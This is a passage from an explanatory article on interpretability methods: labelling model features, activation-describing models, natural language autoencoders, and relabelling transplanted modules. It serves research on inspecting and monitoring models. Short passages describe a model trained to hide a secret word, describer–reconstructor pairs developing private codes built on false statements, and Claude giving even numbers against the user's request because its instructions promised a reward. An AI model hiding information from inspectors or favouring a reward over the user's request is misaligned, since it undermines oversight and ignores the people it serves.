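The researchers labelled about 12,000 components, mostly sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2, along with individual neurons from a chat version of Llama-3.1. In the intervention test, a judge model chose among three sets of generated text, so random guessing would score 33 per cent.

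Labels from activating texts generally did better than labels from effects on the input test but did worse on the intervention test. For the Llama neurons, labels from activating texts scored 86 per cent on the input test, compared with 71 for vocabulary projection and 74 for token change. For features in Gemma-2's residual stream, labels from activating texts scored 49 per cent on the intervention test, compared with 57 for vocabulary projection and 55 for token change. A feature's effects are therefore the first thing to check when choosing one for steering.

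Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results. On Gemma-2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. The exception was a more elaborate version of the activating-text method, which writes several labels and keeps the one that best predicts the feature's activity. This version beat the combinations on the input test, which measures something close to what it selects labels for.

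However, a combined label can pass both tests without satisfying the joint view, which requires both results to concern the same property. One way to combine labels was to join them end to end. If the resulting label is "political events; days, weeks and months", the first half may pass the input test and the second half the intervention test.

Sometimes a single interpretation explains both a component's inputs and its effects. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The researchers interpret it as promoting the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who saw only the activating texts might amplify the feature expecting text about business and get text about war instead.

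The researchers compared labels from inputs with labels from effects by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the label from effects was a more general version of the label from inputs. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. These figures probably overstate how well the labels agree in general, because the comparison included only labels that had passed the researchers' tests.

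An input label also depends on the texts used to find it. Researchers call a feature "dead" if it never activates on a given collection of texts. In one study, researchers wrote prompts for 1,850 dead features, based on the words that each one affected. The prompts activated 62 per cent of those in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. These features could already affect the model's output, but the collection lacked inputs that would activate them. The problem is worse for a transplanted module, because its old input label comes from a collection it may never receive again.

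### How to ask a model about an activation

The methods so far need many examples or interventions for each feature. Giving a language model a single activation and asking it for a description would be easier. The model that writes the description is called the describer, and the model under study is called the target.

*Patchscopes*, which inserts an activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is", needs no training when the model describing the activation is a copy of the model it came from. LatentQA instead trains the describing model on questions and answers about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends LatentQA with more varied training. One of its tests uses a model trained to play a version of Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word such as "tree" but never uses the word.

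1. The researchers run the target on a prompt that doesn't contain the secret word, and record the activations at a layer halfway through.
2. They write a prompt for the describer that contains the layer's number, a question mark as a placeholder for each recorded vector, and a question about the secret.
3. After the describer's second layer, they add each recorded vector to the vector at its placeholder.
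4. The remaining layers process the result, and the describer writes its answer.

If h is the vector at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, the new vector is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), the result is (3, 9). The result is the same if v = (0, 200), so the describer receives the direction of an activation but not its length.

They trained the describer on about a million examples: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a recorded stretch of text. All the activations used in training came from the original model, never from a version with a secret. The describer still found the Taboo word in Gemma-2 9B 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examines activations.

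A model asked to describe a component of another network is itself a rerouted module, because its layers learned to process words and now receive vectors from the middle of that network. The dispute over what a receiver contributes therefore applies to it too.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether descriptions of a target model's activations contain any information from the model beyond the text it was given. They began with an existing benchmark of simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. A describer trained by the LatentQA method on activations from Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent correctly. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and the question, but no activations, also got 64 per cent. With the Ministral model, the describer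 got 61 per cent and text alone got 68.

The describer might still have used the activations, but only to recover the input text, which Li and colleagues call inversion. To test whether this was possible, they trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. It again averaged 64 per cent. A describer that relies on inversion conveys the target's input and adds its own general knowledge.

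For a stricter test, they trained targets on biographies of made-up people, so the facts were in the targets' weights but not in the prompt. The table shows how often each method gave a person's correct country.

| What the target had learned | Text only | Trained describer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the person's name | 36% | 72% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | 2% | 3% |
| Made-up names and made-up facts | 0% | 0% |

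When the facts suit the names, anyone can guess some of the facts from the names. Shuffling the facts prevents this, and the describer then did hardly better than text alone. Its answers matched the unshuffled facts more often than the facts the target had learned, so it was apparently recovering the name and guessing from it.

Li and colleagues then tested the reverse case by teaching made-up facts to the describer and giving it activations from a target that had never learned them. The describer still produced the made-up facts for 12 to 45 per cent of questions, depending on the topic, although a faithful description would have contained none of them. Lucky guesses may explain some of this, since each question had only about ten possible answers.

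Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled biographies. Their describer had never learned the facts either, but its accuracy rose from about 5 per cent before training to about 14 per cent with the full training data, averaged over three open models. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 per cent. The Taboo results are also evidence that inversion isn't the complete explanation, because the secret word isn't in the text. So describers can convey something from the target's weights. But 14 per cent accuracy is low, and Li and colleagues are right that a description means little without controls.

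Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce inversion with better training questions. They split a target's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text, but might be answerable from its activations. Along with other changes, this raised the score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They still call the capability gains marginal and report that the describers often hallucinate.

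They also found that repeating a question helps. On a Taboo task, single answers were right 47 per cent of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94 per cent were right, but this left only 19 per cent of the questions. But agreement doesn't rule out the problem that Li and colleagues found, because a describer that infers someone's country from their name may well give the same answer ten times.

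### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a built-in check on its descriptions, which is how well the original activation can be reconstructed from them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the target model, a describer and a reconstructor. The describer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, turns those paragraphs into a vector ĥ. Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text that led to each activation, and training then minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructions recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

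Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose the describer labels every red patch "green" and every green patch "red", and the reconstructor turns "green" into the vector for red and "red" into the vector for green. The reconstructions are then perfect even though every description is false. As with the swapping adapter in the toy network, the training objective doesn't determine which word goes with which colour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require any meaningful relation between the words and the activation. To keep the descriptions sensible, they rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from the style of those summaries.

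Some evidence suggests that the objection matters in practice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used a synthetic setting where the correct descriptions were known. Describers and reconstructors that were trained together developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements.

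Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information is probably not hidden in the exact wording. However, this test would miss the swap of "red" and "green", since a French translation would swap *rouge* and *vert* too. When the researchers deleted individual claims, deleting true ones harmed the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check any particular claim.

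Intervention is a better way to catch such a swap. In one experiment, a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, and made related changes such as "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both descriptions back into vectors and added the difference between them to Claude's activation. In about half the attempts, Claude then ended the second line with a new rhyme, most often "mouse" or "house". With the swapped colours, changing "red" to "green" in a description would push the target towards red, which would expose the error.

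In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) addressed the doubt about text-only controls by asking Qwen3-8B about the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Simple inversion can't easily explain this, because recovering the text would at best let Qwen answer as accurately as it did from the original. But the describer may have inferred the author's age from clues in the activation, so Qwen may not have represented the age itself.

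As training continued, the reconstructions improved, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the methods Qwen used on maths problems. This supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction, since the details that help most with reconstruction aren't always those an inspector needs.

Describers have a more basic limitation with transplanted modules. In the toy network with the identity adapter, a red patch produces the same vector, (1, 0), that a handwritten seven used to produce. A describer that receives only the vector can't distinguish the two cases. If it was trained on the original network, it will output "seven" for both. A researcher can discover the red patches only by looking at the network's new inputs.

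It's hard to predict how well a describer will work when it doesn't exactly match the model it describes. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral describer on Llama's activations, it scored at most 20 per cent on any of the simple-fact categories, compared with 41 to 84 per cent for a Llama describer. But in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), NLAs still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes features from a different model by first passing them through an adapter, so errors in the adapter could become errors in the label.

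### When two explanations pass the same tests

More than one label can pass the same intervention test. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as an example of good testing, but the result would also fit the label "the answer is Austin". To tell the labels apart, a tester could ask for the state's largest city instead. If the feature stands for Texas, the same replacement should change "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

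Even a label that predicts both inputs and effects can be wrong about how a network normally works. Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits has three internal numbers, a, b and c, and answers "seven" when a + 2c is greater than 0.5. Sevens give a = 1 and b = 1, ones give a = 0 and b = 0, and c is always 0.

An obvious explanation is that a represents the digit. Another is that the average of b and c represents it, since this average is 0.5 for sevens and 0 for ones. To test the second explanation, a researcher can add the same amount to b and c so that their average for one kind of image matches the average for the other.

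| Case | a | b | c | a + 2c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seven | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | seven |
| A one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | one |
| A one, with a taken from a seven | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | seven |
| A one, with the average taken from a seven | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | seven |
| A seven, with the average taken from a one | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | one |

Both explanations pass the input test and the intervention test. But without an intervention, the average has no effect, because c is always 0 and later layers ignore b. The intervention created a new route to the answer by moving c away from 0. Setting b and c to zero one at a time would reveal this, since neither change affects any answer. Checking whether the altered values ever occur in normal use would also reveal it.

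The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, mentioned at the start, allowed arbitrarily complicated maps, but here a simple average is enough to produce a second explanation. This is a particular danger with adapters trained on correct answers, because they often give the receiver values it never got in its original network.

Some interpretations are harder to tell apart. In another test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones, because its instructions said even numbers would earn a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations, Claude gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the descriptions captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency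 towards certain answers, since each would respond to the intervention the same way.

### Relabelling a transplanted module

Someone who has transplanted a module can combine these checks into a four-step procedure. The first step is to decide which vector they are labelling, whether it comes before or after the adapter, and how far downstream to count the components that use it.

To relabel a transplanted module from its new inputs, a researcher can run the joined network on the kind of data it will receive, collect the inputs that activate the module most, and write a label without consulting the old one. The researcher can then test the label on fresh inputs, including some that separate properties that usually occur together, such as a digit's shape and its background colour. If a model writes or ranks the labels, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) provides a useful check,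 which keeps the list of candidate labels fixed and swaps in an activation from a different input. If the ranking stays the same, it comes from the labelling model's prior rather than from the activation.

To test a module's effect, researchers can write down what its label predicts, then replace the module's activity with its activity on another input. Values taken from real inputs are safer than arbitrary large ones, although even a swap can produce abnormal values, as in the digit reader. If a random change of the same size has the same effect, the result provides little evidence about the label.

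A researcher can replace the sender with noise in two ways, and each tests something different. The first is to retrain the adapter on clusters of noise, as Smith and colleagues did. If the joined network does as well as before, its original success was no evidence that the sender and receiver represent similar things. The second is to keep the trained adapter and feed it vectors unrelated to the current input, which is close to the text-only control that Li and colleagues used. If the answers are still as accurate, the receiver was getting them from the question or from its own training.

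Researchers can compare the modified network with the untouched receiver in two ways. They can check whether the adapter's output resembles the activations that the receiver normally gets at the same place. They can also repeat the intervention in the original network, and if it has the same effect there, the effect comes from the receiver rather than the transplant. A text-only language model has no normal response to a photograph, so the nearest comparison is its response to a written description of the same scene.

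| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel on new inputs | an old label that no longer fits what activates the module | whether anything uses the information |
| Intervene | a label that fits the inputs but not the effect | whether the network normally works this way |
| Noise, with the adapter trained again | good performance as evidence of a shared representation | whether the sender and receiver share one anyway |
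| Noise, with the adapter unchanged | answers that don't depend on the sender | which property of the input the answers depend on |
| Compare with the untouched receiver | effects and values mistaken for ordinary ones | whether the module's old use should still determine its label |

In the toy network with the identity adapter, the input and intervention tests favoured different labels. A useful label would record that red patches cause the vector, that the reader outputs "seven", and that the adapter is responsible for the pairing. If an engineer later changes the adapter, they will know which part of the label to check again.
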